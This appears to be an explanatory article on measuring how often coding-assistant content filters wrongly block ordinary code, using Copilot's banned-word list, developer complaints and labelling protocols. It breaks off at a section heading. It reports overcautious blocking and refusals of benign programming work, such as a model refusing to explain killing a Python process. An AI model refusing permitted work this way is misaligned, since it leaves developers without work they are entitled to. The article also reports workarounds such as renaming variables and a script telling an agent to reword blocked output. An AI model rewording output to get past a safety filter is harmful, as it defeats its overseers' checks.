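# Measuring how often word-list and classifier filters in coding assistants block ordinary source code

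## What the filters check and how a wrongful block is counted

Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor suggest, explain or edit source code using a large language model, an AI system trained to predict text. Vendors place content filters around the model to stop offensive or dangerous text, but these filters sometimes stop ordinary programming too. A wrongful block occurs when a filter stops, cuts short or reroutes legitimate software work.

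In an undated post, *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*, a data analyst described what looks like a wrongful block. The analyst wanted seven short functions, each returning one column of a small table about five Canadian cities. Copilot correctly wrote the functions for population, median age and median income. On `immigrant_percent`, it stopped making suggestions in the comment describing the function, in the function's name, and in the line that selects the column. It completed `university_percent`, stalled at the same three points on `transgender_percent`, and then completed `data_scientist_percent`. The last column was a control. The Canadian census does not count data scientists, so if Copilot stalled only on rarely tabulated statistics, it should have stalled there too.

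The test has a good control, but it comes from a single user and doesn't establish the cause. The analyst suspected safety measures in the underlying model. GitHub had also built a list of 1,170 words into Copilot, as NYU's *Banned* reported, and a word list could produce the same empty suggestion. The test also doesn't show how common such stalls are. No public study has run a deployed assistant's filter over a representative sample of repositories (the project folders where programmers keep code), so any figure for how often wrongful blocks occur is either an estimate or a measurement of something narrower.

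### One request, from editor to screen

When a developer types `get_` and pauses, Copilot first collects the code before and after the cursor, the file's name and type, information from adjacent open tabs, and the project's structure and file paths, according to Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow*. The resulting prompt contains far more than the developer typed, so a word in a neighbouring tab can trigger a filter while the developer is working on something else.

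The prompt then goes to a proxy server. Salva, who was a vice president of product at GitHub when he wrote *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, says the proxy tests the prompt for toxic language (hate speech, sexual content, violence, evidence of self-harm), relevance to software, and attempts to trick the model into revealing how it works. If the prompt passes, it goes to the model, and the response returns through the same proxy, which repeats the toxicity and relevance tests. The proxy also checks the response for obvious bugs and security holes, strings such as email addresses and hard-coded credentials, and, if an administrator has turned this on, long matches with public code. It truncates or discards a response that fails any of these tests.

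GitHub's current *Application card* for inline suggestions is less detailed than Salva's older account but gives the same order of context, model and output filter. It adds that the system prompt, the standing instructions that the vendor puts before each request, includes an instruction to refuse requests that may breach GitHub's guidelines. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat says that filtering may still apply when customers connect their own model. A block rate measured on the model alone may therefore not hold for the product built on it.

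How a block appears to the developer depends on the feature. When a filter discards an inline suggestion, the developer sees an empty space, just as when the model produces no suggestion. Chat usually shows a message, but it isn't always helpful. Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilots Obtuse Responsible AI Refusal* (2024) describes a developer who asked about the difference between TestInitialize and ClassInitialize, two markers used in automated tests, and was told only that the response "is redacted to meet Responsible AI policies". The complaint was merged with another about public-code matches, so the cause of even this visible block is unclear.

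A block can halt the whole job when the assistant is an agent, which carries out a task over many steps. In *How to turn this off?*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, Drake (2026) reported halts across several unrelated projects and noticed that they happened when the agent was writing out text such as a software licence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a consistent explanation in *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?*, attributing the message mainly to its efforts to prevent the copying of existing material and acknowledging that users with no such aim also see it. A tally of wrongful blocks should count these separately because they are unrelated to offensive words.

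### Word lists, classifiers and the model itself

A word-list filter flags text that matches an entry in a fixed list. According to Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*, each entry is either an exact match or a regular expression, which is a pattern that can match many strings. The same text always gets the same result, so anyone who has the list and knows the matching rule can test the filter on a laptop.

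A classifier filter fires when a trained model scores text above a threshold. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one that sorts text into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each as safe, low, medium or high. Whether a given word triggers a block depends on the words around it and on the grade at which the operator chooses to block. To measure such a filter, a researcher needs the classifier itself and the operator's setting. Microsoft includes both classifiers and blocklists in the default policies for its Azure OpenAI service, so both can check the same request.

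A refusal is a separate case, because the model itself declines the task in its answer and no filter has fired. How often a model refuses can depend on the instructions in the system prompt. *SkillShield* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the text of 731 harmless programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. It counted no refusals on safety grounds under five existing defences, two of them classifier filters. The paper's own defence adds security instructions to the system prompt. On the same tasks, one way of writing those instructions produced refusals 0.11 to 0.14% of the time on average, while the worst combination of instructions and model reached 16.3%.

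A single "refusal rate" that combines word-list blocks, classifier blocks and the model's own refusals hides which of them stopped a request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested whether an earlier exchange changes a model's willingness to answer. Jordan logged the providers' classifier blocks separately from the models' own refusals, noting that nothing said in a conversation can lift a classifier block. Retraining the model to be more permissive would not remove one either. A bad list entry needs deleting, an over-sensitive classifier needs a new threshold or better training data, and a model that refuses too often may only need different instructions.

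Filter blocks and refusals written by the model can be hard to tell apart in a log. Microsoft returns an error when its filter blocks a prompt. Anthropic returns a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", and its *Handle streaming refusals* page warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss these blocks. According to the same page, refusals written by the model arrive as ordinary text. Anthropic's billing guide for Claude Fable 5, however, says that both kinds arrive with the "refusal" stop reason and that a category field names the classifier. A researcher should record that field and also check a sample of the apparently normal answers for refusals written in prose.

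### The parts of code a filter reads

A plain-text filter treats a program as one long string, but for measurement it helps to divide the program into parts. An identifier is a name the programmer chose for a variable, function, class or other program element, such as `get_immigrant_percent`. Its subtokens are the words inside it, here `get`, `immigrant` and `percent`. A schema field is a named column or attribute in a database, form or data format, such as `immigrant_percent` in the analyst's table. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer skips. String literals are text that the program handles as data, such as "Toronto" or an error message. Configuration holds settings, such as `kill_timeout: 30`, which tells a server how long to wait before ending a process.

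It matters which part of the code triggers a block, because some parts are harder to reword than others. A comment is easy to rephrase, but renaming a schema field can break every program that reads the table. Some industries also have no neutral substitute for a blocked word. A commenter in the GitHub discussion *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects* pointed out that in fashion, age and gender are integral to how the software describes its customers. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked* recalled a game project that ran into trouble over harmless technical terms like "explode" and "destroy".

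The matching rule also determines which parts of the code a word list can catch, so two filters with identical lists can have very different error rates. The regular expression `\bgender\b`, in which `\b` marks the edge of a word, matches `user.gender` but not `userGender`. It also misses `gender_id`, because regular expressions normally treat the underscore as part of a word. Without the edge marks and with capitalization ignored, the pattern matches all three, but the same kind of pattern for `sex` also matches `Essex`.

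### Three rates from one table

Vendors accept some wrongful blocks because the text they want to stop can do real damage. Salva mentions vulgar language and attempts to bait the model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* names malware and dangerous laboratory methods, and acknowledges that benign security work and life-science research can trigger the same classifiers. Whether the filter is worth its wrongful blocks depends heavily on how rare the abuse is.

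Consider a million suggestions, of which 1 in 10,000 is abusive. The filter catches 90% of the abusive ones and fires on 1% of the legitimate ones. (These numbers are invented for the arithmetic; they do not describe any product.)

| | Filter fires | Filter does not fire | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abusive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

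The firing rate is the share of all checked items on which the filter fires, rightly or wrongly (10,089 out of 1,000,000, or 1.01%). The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items on which it fires (9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%). Precision is the share of firings that are correct (90 out of 10,089, or 0.89%). More than 99% of the blocks are therefore of legitimate work, even though the filter classifies about 99% of all items correctly.

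In general, if *a* is the abusive share, *c* the share of abuse the filter catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *ac* / (*ac* + (1 − *a*)*f*)

With *a* this small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching every abusive suggestion instead of 90% would raise precision only to 0.99%. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one legitimate suggestion in 11,000. Because precision depends so heavily on the share of abuse in the test data, a published figure means little unless that share is also reported. On a test set split evenly between abuse and ordinary code, the same filter has a precision of 98.9%.

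A filter with low precision may still be worth having, depending on the harm it prevents. In the table, the filter blocks 111 legitimate suggestions for each abusive one it catches. That may be acceptable when the abusive suggestion is functional malware, and too many when it is a rude variable name.

When abuse is much rarer than firings, as it is here, the firing rate and the false-positive rate are nearly equal. A researcher who runs a filter over ordinary repositories and can't inspect every hit can therefore use the firing rate to approximate the false-positive rate, provided abuse is that rare in the sample.

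### From requests to sessions

Each of these rates needs a unit of count, such as a word, suggestion, request, file, session or repository. The analyst's stalls affected two of seven functions, or 29%, and the only file, or 100%. Both figures are correct, but a vendor could quote the smaller and a user the larger. A single call to Azure OpenAI can also be counted two ways, because an application may request several completions at once and the filter may block only some of them. Microsoft notes that requests go through unfiltered when its filtering system is down or too slow, and these should not be counted in the denominator as items the filter passed.

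Developers feel blocks by the session, while logs tend to record them by the request. If each request has a chance *p* of a wrongful block, it escapes with chance 1 − *p*. If the requests are independent, all *n* requests in a session escape with chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one wrongful block is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At a block rate of 0.5% per request, a session of 50 requests has about a 22% chance of at least one block, and an agent that makes 200 requests on one task has a 63% chance. Wu and colleagues counted no refusals on 731 task descriptions, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4% per request, which would interrupt nearly one in five 50-request sessions.

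Real requests are not independent, because the same file, with the same column names, goes into the prompt repeatedly. Microsoft's (2026) transparency note for Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, describes input classifiers that check the conversation history along with each new prompt. Anthropic tells developers to reset the conversation after a classifier refusal because continuing without a reset brings more refusals. At a given average block rate, such clustering means that fewer sessions are affected but each affected session has more blocks. If a filter blocks every request in some sessions and none in the rest, a 0.5% rate per request makes 0.5% of sessions useless. At that same average rate, the share of 50-request sessions that are interrupted could be anywhere from 0.5% to about 22%, and only session-level data can narrow that range.

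Fallback, which passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, also makes wrongful blocks harder to count. After one fallback, Anthropic can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute model for about an hour. A log of classifier firings would show only one block, even though the developer might have spent the hour working with a weaker model. The response names the model that answered, so a tally can count the rerouted requests too.

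## What GitHub Copilot's word list stopped

In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that GitHub Copilot came with a list of 1,170 banned words. According to NYU, Copilot didn't respond to prompts that contained a listed word and didn't generate output that contained one.

GitHub had stored the words as hashes, which are strings of characters computed from text and from which the original text is hard to recover. A filter can hash each word in a prompt and check whether the result is on the list, so the vendor can ship the list without showing slurs to anyone who opens the file. Dolan-Gavitt still recovered the words.

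Besides slurs, the list contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries looked more like an attempt to avoid embarrassment than to shield users from offensive text. He doubted that regulation was the cause and suspected that, altruism aside, no company wants to be the subject of the next viral thread about AI going wrong. But filtering such words can block ordinary source code. A slur seldom belongs in a program, but an online shop needs "Israel" in its list of countries, and a table of Canadian election results may well have a column called `liberal`.

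Hashing also limits how a filter can match words. The hashes of `gender` and `user_gender` are unrelated, so the filter finds `gender` in the longer name only if it first splits the name at the underscore. The NYU research doesn't include Copilot's rule for splitting names, but developers' complaints contain some clues.

### What developers reported

Many of the complaints concern gender and sex. The developer who opened the GitHub discussion *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects* said that Copilot shut down on most files in projects where gender comes up often. The developer called this a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented, but admitted that it might look like an edge case. The problem is fairly common, since even the Titanic passenger list, which many data-science courses use for a first exercise, has a column called `Sex`. A later reply said that the behaviour was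 continuing and seemed unlikely to go away.

The discussion spread to Lemmy, a network of user-run forums, under the title *Copilot purposely stops working on code that contains hardcoded banned words*. A developer of school software reported there that Copilot would write `HomePhone` but not `Gender`, and that it stopped whenever the code dealt with gender or ethnicity. A hospital employee quoted in the thread was trying to reconcile how old and new systems stored sex and gender identity.

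Microsoft says that Copilot filters personal data such as names and addresses out of prompts. The `HomePhone` comparison helps to rule out that filter as the reason Copilot stops working on people's records, because a personal-data filter would be more likely to block a home phone number than gender.

Other reports involve code that only resembles sensitive words. According to the Lemmy thread's opening post, Copilot also refuses to help when a developer marks transactional data with the prefix `trans_`. Another commenter reported a problem with typing `assert`, a common command that checks whether a condition holds. Copilot suggested nothing after `ass` but offered a completion after `asse`.

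A developer was writing a script to detect slurs on Lemmy, and Copilot would not work until the developer removed the list of common slurs from the file. In this case, the file did contain words the filter was presumably built to catch.

In most of these cases, Copilot stopped making suggestions without showing a message, and the developer had to guess why. The guesses are reasonable, but the developers could not observe the filter directly, and the examples NYU gives from the 2021 list include neither "gender" nor "sex". Copilot may have stopped for another reason in some cases.

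### Clues to how the filter worked

If the `assert` report is accurate, the filter apparently compared whole words, as one would expect with a hashed list. The first three letters of `assert` form a rude word, but the first four don't. A filter that searched for the rude word anywhere in the text would have kept firing after the fourth letter. If the same filter also fired on `trans_`, it must have split names at underscores.

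One reply in the GitHub discussion suggested getting around the filter by putting `x_` in front of a blocked name. This fails if the filter splits names at underscores, because it would still find `gender` in `x_gender`. A Lemmy commenter proposed writing `jander` throughout and replacing it with the real name at the end. That would get past any exact match, but another commenter objected that renaming a valid variable makes code harder to read and more prone to error.

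The reports also suggest that filtering happened at two different stages. In the test on Canadian cities, the analyst's table contained both `immigrant_percent` and `transgender_percent`. Copilot still wrote the function for `university_percent` correctly, and it could hardly have produced that column name without the table in its prompt. So the two sensitive words did not block the prompt. An output filter better explains the stalls, which came where Copilot would have had to write one of those words. If the proxy truncated the response, as Salva says it can, a suggestion cut off just before "immigrant" would look like the stall the analyst saw.

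The slur-detection script fits a prompt filter instead, because Copilot started working again once words already in the file were deleted. The complaint that Copilot stopped working in most of a project's files also fits a prompt filter. An output filter makes the developer type one word by hand, while a prompt filter can disable the assistant for as long as the word stays in the context. A count of blocked words would miss this difference.

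This assumes that the reports describe the same filter, which they may not. They come from different people, probably using different versions of Copilot, and GitHub could have changed the list between reports.

### Autocomplete and chat

Some developers tried to reproduce the problem and couldn't. One Lemmy commenter asked Copilot for a script to sort a file of contacts by gender, and then asked it to show the trans people in bold. Copilot did both. Another commenter replied that the first had used Copilot Chat, which takes requests in ordinary language, whereas the complaints were about autocomplete. The second commenter tried to get autocomplete to write a similar script, and it failed.

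The word "gender" therefore didn't stop every part of Copilot. A developer whose autocomplete stalls on a column name may be able to get the same code from chat, although they would have to leave the line and describe the task in a sentence. A block rate measured for one feature can't be assumed to hold for the other. The comparison is rough because two people ran it on different machines and neither recorded a version number.

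A third commenter remembered no trouble using Copilot on census data with categories such as transgender and homosexual, but wondered whether that was only because the code had changed by the end. The commenter then wrote more code that named each minority explicitly, and again had no trouble. It is unclear from the comment whether this was chat or autocomplete. Others in the thread guessed that the filter depended on an account setting or the user's country, but nobody tested either idea. Anyone repeating these tests should record the feature, version, account type and region, because any of them might explain why the reports conflict.

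### Visible blocks without an explanation

In December 2024, a complaint about Chat's block message had more votes than any other open issue on Microsoft's feedback site for Visual Studio, its programming environment, according to Visual Studio Magazine. The complaint, "Response is blocked by Responsible AI policy", came from the developer whose harmless question about two test markers had been blocked. The developer had asked Microsoft for a link explaining the policy, and the issue was still "under investigation".

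The votes don't all concern one filter, because the merged thread also covers public-code matches and mentions links that Copilot removed to protect the user's privacy. A public-code match could plausibly have caused the original block too. A question about standard test markers is likely to produce a standard example, and Salva says that matches are much more common when Copilot has little existing code to work from. But the message cited a different policy, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without Microsoft's logs.

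Drake's report on Cursor's forum, *How to turn this off?*, shows similar confusion over who was responsible. Drake was using Claude Opus 4.5 through Cursor when the agent began stopping with the message "Output blocked by content filtering policy". Cursor's staff attributed the block to Claude's own filters, said no Cursor setting could turn it off, and suggested switching to another model. Drake replied that Cursor had recently introduced a bug into its filters, and later suspected a careless update. Staff then confirmed that the error came from Anthropic. The error's technical details marked it as "expected" and not worth retrying, so they offered little help to someone trying to generate a licence file.

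The forum exchange gave Drake an idea for a workaround: a small script that would notice each block and tell the agent to reword its output and try again. If developers automate their way around blocks like this, the complaints may stop while the blocks continue to cost time and money. (The misuse classifiers that guard against malware and dangerous biology cause separate blocks in coding agents, with different triggers.)

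### What GitHub discloses in 2026

Copilot still has content filters. In November 2025, Microsoft employee jorgebalderas (2025) wrote in *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* that the proxy screens prompts for "toxic or inappropriate language" before they reach the model. In its current card for inline suggestions, GitHub defines content filtering as a system that scans prompts and responses for harmful, offensive or insecure content, and it uses the same definition for Copilot's agents.

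GitHub describes Chat's filter less consistently. In the application card, GitHub mentions only harmful content and says that Chat may include the filter "at times". In another description, it also lists offensive and off-topic content. The filters themselves may differ, or the descriptions may differ only because different people wrote them at different times.

These descriptions give only broad categories, without the listed words, the matching rule or the score at which a classifier would block, so they don't show whether the list of 1,170 words is still used in any form. One indirect clue is GitHub's warning that Copilot's summary of a pull request (a proposed change to a project, with its description) may repeat offensive terms from it. A filter that stopped every prompt and output containing a listed word would keep those words out of the summary. So for pull requests, at least, GitHub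 either doesn't apply such a list or applies a much narrower one. The warning doesn't show whether the list still applies to code completion, where the complaints began.

GitHub's safety tests don't measure how often the filter wrongly blocks ordinary code either. The company tests Copilot for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, protected material, jailbreaks and vulnerable code, using prompts written to provoke a bad response. Such tests find harmful text that the filter misses. To measure wrongful blocks, GitHub would need to run ordinary code through the filter and count how often it is blocked.

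When GitHub tries out a new model on some of its users, it measures the "shown rate" along with how often developers accept suggestions. Wrongful blocks should lower the shown rate, because discarded suggestions don't reach the screen. But GitHub's account of these trials contains no figures, and the rate could also fall because the model had less to suggest.

GitHub has published a rate for a different filter. Salva says about 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code, and that the matches cluster in new projects and new files. His guide has no corresponding figure for toxic language, although the same proxy runs both checks. A count of toxicity blocks, with a hand-checked sample to show how many were wrong, would provide much of the information missing from the complaints.

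### Complaints without a denominator

The complaints establish that developers doing ordinary work run into blocks, and they show what those blocks look like. They can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many requests went through without trouble. The number of complaints depends on three things:

complaints = *N* × *p* × *r*

Here *N* is the number of requests, *p* is the share that a filter wrongly blocks, and *r* is the share of those blocks that lead to a complaint. As an invented example, suppose a product has handled a million requests and a forum has ten complaints about wrongful blocks. Those ten complaints are consistent with a block rate of 1 in 100,000 if every wrongful block produces a complaint, and with a rate of 1% if only one in a thousand does.

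The value of *r* probably also differs between features. When a filter blocks autocomplete, no suggestion appears, and the developer has to notice this, suspect a filter and work out which word triggered it before reporting the block. In chat, the developer sees a message saying that a block occurred. The large number of votes for the Visual Studio complaint may therefore reflect how visible its blocks were more than how often they happened.

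The complaint's top ranking is also weak evidence because the list covered only open issues. It may have ranked first partly because Microsoft had fixed the others or because it had stayed open long enough to gather votes. The count of known blocks is incomplete too. Drake reported several but had copied the request ID of only one, and Cursor's staff said they knew of no other users hitting the error unexpectedly.

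The Canadian analyst's controlled test, *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*, is better evidence than another complaint, but it is too small to prove much. Copilot stalled on two of the seven functions, the two with sensitive column names. If two functions stalled at random, they would be those two about once in 21 tries. The three stalls within each function add little evidence because they all involve the same word. The analyst also proposed the keyword theory only after both functions had stalled, which makes the coincidence less surprising than 1 in 21 suggests.

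A larger test would take little effort. It could use ten sensitive and ten neutral column names, in random order and in otherwise identical files. If Copilot stalled ten times, the probability that the stalls would fall on exactly the ten sensitive names by chance is 1 in 184,756, so that result would show convincingly that the words cause the stalls. The block rate in everyday work would still depend on how often programmers use such words.

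## Deciding which blocks are wrong

Calculating a filter's false-positive rate requires deciding which items are legitimate. The decision is easy for a column called `gender`, but developers disagree about `master` and `slave`. Two researchers who classify those names differently will get different rates from the same filter and code.

### Six reasons a listed word appears in code

Each snippet below contains a word that a filter might list. The file name in the fourth row is real, and the rest is invented.

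| Snippet | Listed word | Reason it appears |
|---|---|---|
| `os.kill(pid, signal.SIGTERM)` | kill | Technical sense |
| `patient.sex = row["sex"]` | sex | Domain term |
| `if word in {"moron", "imbecile"}: hide(comment)` | moron | Word quoted in order to handle it |
| `load("VarusExpirationTimer.luaobj")` | sex | Accidental letter match |
| `slave_db.copy_from(master_db)` | slave | Disputed convention |
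| `raise ValueError("Learn to type, moron")` | moron | Real abuse |

Killing a process means sending it a signal, usually one that ends it. *XSTest* (2023), a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, has one category for words with both a safe and an unsafe meaning and another for words that are safe because of their target, as in killing weeds. `kill` fits the second category better, because the process does end but nobody gets hurt. Models as well as filters can misclassify such uses. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a version of Llama-2-7B, a small, older model, refused to answer "How can I kill a Python process?" because it misclassified the question as a request for help with something illegal or harmful. A version trained to explain what a request means before answering it identified the question as one about programming and mentioned the `kill` command.

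In a patient record, `sex` has its everyday meaning, so telling technical senses from ordinary ones doesn't help decide whether a block is wrong. The word is legitimate there because the code deals with a legitimate subject. Hospitals, for example, need the field to interpret test results, so their software has to store it.

The third snippet quotes an insult to hide comments that contain it, much like the slur-detection script that stopped Copilot. Philosophers call this mentioning a word, as opposed to using it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could tell the two apart in replies that repeat a hateful or false claim to rebut it. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech. When asked directly whether these replies were hateful, it wrongly flagged about 9%. The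 model is old, and the replies were prose. Code may be harder in one respect, because a bare list of slurs has no surrounding sentence to express disapproval. The only sign of its purpose may be a function called `hide` or the name of the file.

The fourth match is an accident of spelling. Engadget's *UK porn filter blocks League of Legends update* (2014) reports that a filter at Britain's four largest internet providers stopped the update because two file names contained the letters "sex". In `VarusExpirationTimer`, those letters run from the end of one word into the start of the next. Players saw only a "file not found" error, so they could not tell from it that a filter was the cause. A filter that splits names into words before matching them would avoid this mistake.

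The last snippet insults whoever made the typing error. It contains the same word as the comment filter in the third row, so a word list that blocks one will also block the other. Word lists can also miss offensive content in real software. In a message to the Linux kernel mailing list (2012), a developer apologized on Microsoft's behalf for the constant `0xB16B00B5`, which reads as "big boobs" if some digits stand for letters. A list of English words would not contain this constant. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Harmfulness Testing for Code Large Language Models*, found that models notice offensive words less well in identifiers than in comments.

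### Names that developers disagree about

Programmers have long called a controlling device or database the master and the one that follows it the slave. The Inclusive Naming Initiative, which the Linux Foundation and several technology companies founded to replace terms that may exclude people, recommends dropping this pair immediately. It considers a word's sense, so it accepts "mastermind", which refers to skill rather than domination, and "disable" for switching off an application. But it also recommends replacing "abort" when possible, although `abort()` is a standard function in C. A researcher who assumed that filters should block every term marked for replacement would therefore count a block on `abort()` as correct.

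The engineering association IEEE (2025) has an active standard that lists deprecated terms and acceptable replacements, while NIST, the US standards agency, withdrew its guidance on inclusive language. However, Daley (2025) pointed out in *AUTH48 and "Guidance for NIST Staff on Using Inclusive Language"* that NIST kept the table of examples under the heading "Plain Language", with advice such as writing "allowlist" for "whitelist". Individual projects make their own decisions. *From Codebases to LLMs* (Tan, Rahman and Tan, 2026) reports that Linux kernel developers removed a function called `d_genocide()`, and that most of the repositories scanned for the study contained terms from the initiative's list.

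The best evidence of developers' own opinions is a survey by Tayeb and Alahmadi (2026), in *The Perception and Impact of Non-inclusive Language in Software Artifacts*. They invited open-source contributors on GitHub to answer anonymously, received 1,517 responses, and analysed the 1,212 that were complete. The survey covered terms such as "whitelist", "master/slave", "man hours" and "dummy value", taken mainly from a list that Twitter's engineers published in 2020. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each term is non-inclusive in software, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

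"Master/slave" had the highest average score, slightly above the neutral 3, and "dummy value" had the lowest. Of the 1,212 respondents, 940 disagreed or were neutral about more terms than they agreed about, and the other 272 mostly agreed. Some of the 940 were neutral, so not all of them rejected the concern, but 76% of the 940 said that the terms have no impact in the context of software. Of the 272, more than half said that such terms harm inclusion and the diversity of their team, and over 40% reported harm to their sense of belonging.

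Women gave a median score of 3.50 across the terms, against 2.50 for men. Scores were also higher among older respondents, native English speakers and people living in or originally from the United States. These differences were small but remained statistically significant after Tayeb and Alahmadi corrected for multiple comparisons. Among the 272, women were more likely than men to report harm to their sense of belonging (67% against 38%), but that difference was not significant after the correction.

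The sample was 92% male and included only 17 Black respondents, too few to show how Black developers in general regard "master/slave". Tayeb and Alahmadi also note that they presented only suspect terms, which may have prompted people to agree. But the developers most bothered by such language may have left open source before the survey. Tayeb and Alahmadi also didn't ask whether an assistant should stop anyone from typing these words, so even a score of 5 doesn't show that a respondent wants them blocked.

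### Warnings and blocks

The case for intervening doesn't depend on what most developers think. One respondent said of such language, "It erases my existence". People may also be mistreated for objecting in public. In 2018, volunteers who maintain Debian, a version of Linux, argued over weboob, a package whose program names joked about breasts and sex acts. One developer wrote that complaining publicly usually leads to harassment and accusations of oversensitivity. An automatic warning would at least spare people from having to complain themselves.

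The opposing view is that a coding tool should not judge vocabulary. Several survey respondents gave reasons that would support this view. Among the doubters who wrote in a reason, 38% said that the meaning depends on context, and the same share said that developers don't use the terms to offend. Some objected to applying American associations everywhere, and one said that "Black is not associated with race in Japan." Another said that moving away from `master` as GitHub's default branch name had created years of work for their team.

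The two views are sometimes close. When someone in the Debian argument called weboob's names "offensive, plain and simple", another developer replied that they were offensive to some people. He or she found the names funny, but not the homophobic abuse that the program directed at its users. A policy could likewise allow crude names and forbid insults.

For disputed names, a warning seems more suitable than a block. The kernel documentation's *Linux kernel coding style* discourages new uses of "master/slave" and "blacklist/whitelist", except when maintaining an interface that other programs rely on or updating code to match a hardware or protocol specification that already required the terms in 2020. A filter that blocked `slave` would stop work that this rule permits, whereas a warning would let the developer apply the exception. Developers who don't want tools to flag vocabulary may still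 find the warning irritating, so vendors should let them turn it off.

### A labelling protocol

To measure wrongful blocks, a researcher should first write a policy that defines the categories and says which ones the filter may block. The policy should also settle some hard cases, such as whether a crude joke without a target, like Microsoft's constant, counts as abuse, and whether a slur list is legitimate if nothing nearby shows how the program uses it.

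A short definition is not enough to get annotators to agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, asked three groups of 20 people to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with a version of kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The group with detailed guidelines scored 0.78, the group going by personal feeling scored 0.20, and the group with a brief definition of hate speech scored 0.15. The posts were not code, but "offensive identifier" is hardly clearer than "hateful post", so detailed guidelines should help here too.

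Two annotators should then label each item independently. They need to see the surrounding code, the file path and any nearby comments, because `{"moron", "imbecile"}` looks different when `hide(comment)` follows it. They should not know whether the filter fired, since that might sway them. It also helps if they record each item's category instead of a verdict on whether to block it, because the researcher can then apply both a strict and a lenient policy to the same labels without having the code reread.

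Two annotators will agree on some items by luck, especially if most items belong in one category. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two people, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label.

Suppose one annotator labels the six snippets as in the table above, and a second gives the same labels except that she files `slave_db` under technical sense. They agree on five of the six snippets, so *p*ₒ is 0.83. Chance agreement is the product of the two annotators' shares for each category, summed over all categories. Technical sense contributes 1/6 × 2/6. The disputed category contributes nothing, because the second annotator never used it, and the other four contribute 1/6 × 1/6 each. The total is 6/36, or 0.17, so kappa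 is 0.80.

If the annotators had chosen only between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and had split over the same snippet, chance agreement would have been 0.61 and kappa only 0.57. A published kappa therefore means little without the list of labels. (Six items are also far too few for a real estimate.)

The researcher should calculate kappa before the annotators discuss their answers, and then go through the disagreements. Röttger and colleagues point out that annotators disagree either because someone misapplied the guidelines or because the guidelines were inadequate. In this example, the policy probably did not explain that a name with an established technical meaning can still be disputed. The researcher can correct the wording, have both people relabel the affected items, and report any that remain unsettled together with the disputed ones.

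A high kappa shows that two annotators applied a policy consistently, which is possible even with a bad policy. The survey responses differed by gender and native language, so two annotators from similar backgrounds may also agree on a judgement that many other developers would reject.

Tan and colleagues did similar labelling on code in their 2026 study of Linux Foundation repositories. Two annotators checked 252 of the scanner's matches, including 49 that both labelled, with a kappa of 0.73. The annotators judged 95.2% of the 252 matches correct. A match counted as correct if a listed term appeared in the project's own material, and all 12 errors came from third-party or external files that the scanner should have skipped. A harmless `abort` in the project's own code would count as correct, so the 95.2% doesn't estimate how many blocks on these words would be justified.

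### The same labels under two policies

A filter might list "kill", "sex", "moron" and "slave" and split names into words before matching them. A lenient policy treats disputed conventions as legitimate, while a strict one lets the filter block them.

| Snippet | Filter fires | Lenient policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| `os.kill` | Yes | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| `patient.sex` | Yes | Legitimate | Legitimate |
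| List of insults | Yes | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| `VarusExpirationTimer` | No | Legitimate | Legitimate |
| `slave_db` | Yes | Legitimate | May be stopped |
| Insulting error message | Yes | May be stopped | May be stopped |
| **False-positive rate** | | **4 of 5 (80%)** | **3 of 4 (75%)** |
| **Precision** | | **1 of 5 (20%)** | **2 of 5 (40%)** |

The false-positive rates are this high because every snippet is a difficult case. Most code in an ordinary sample contains no listed word. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the filter blocks 100 snippets in an ordinary sample of 10,000, of which 60 are disputed, 10 are abusive and 30 are plainly legitimate. Suppose too that these 100 include every disputed or abusive snippet in the sample. Under the lenient policy, the filter wrongly blocks 90 of 9,990 legitimate snippets, or 0.90%. Under the strict policy, it wrongly blocks 30 of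 9,930, or 0.30%, and precision rises from 10% to 70%.

The 60 disputed snippets account for the whole difference between the two rates. The researcher should publish both rates and list the disputed snippets separately, so that readers who apply a different policy can recalculate the result.

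## Choosing repositories and splitting names into words

A filter's false-positive rate depends on both the code it checks and how annotators label that code. Hospital software full of `sex` columns will produce more blocks than a graphics library under almost any policy. Before labelling starts, the researcher has to sample repositories, split the names in their code into words, and match those words against the filter's list.

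### Drawing the sample

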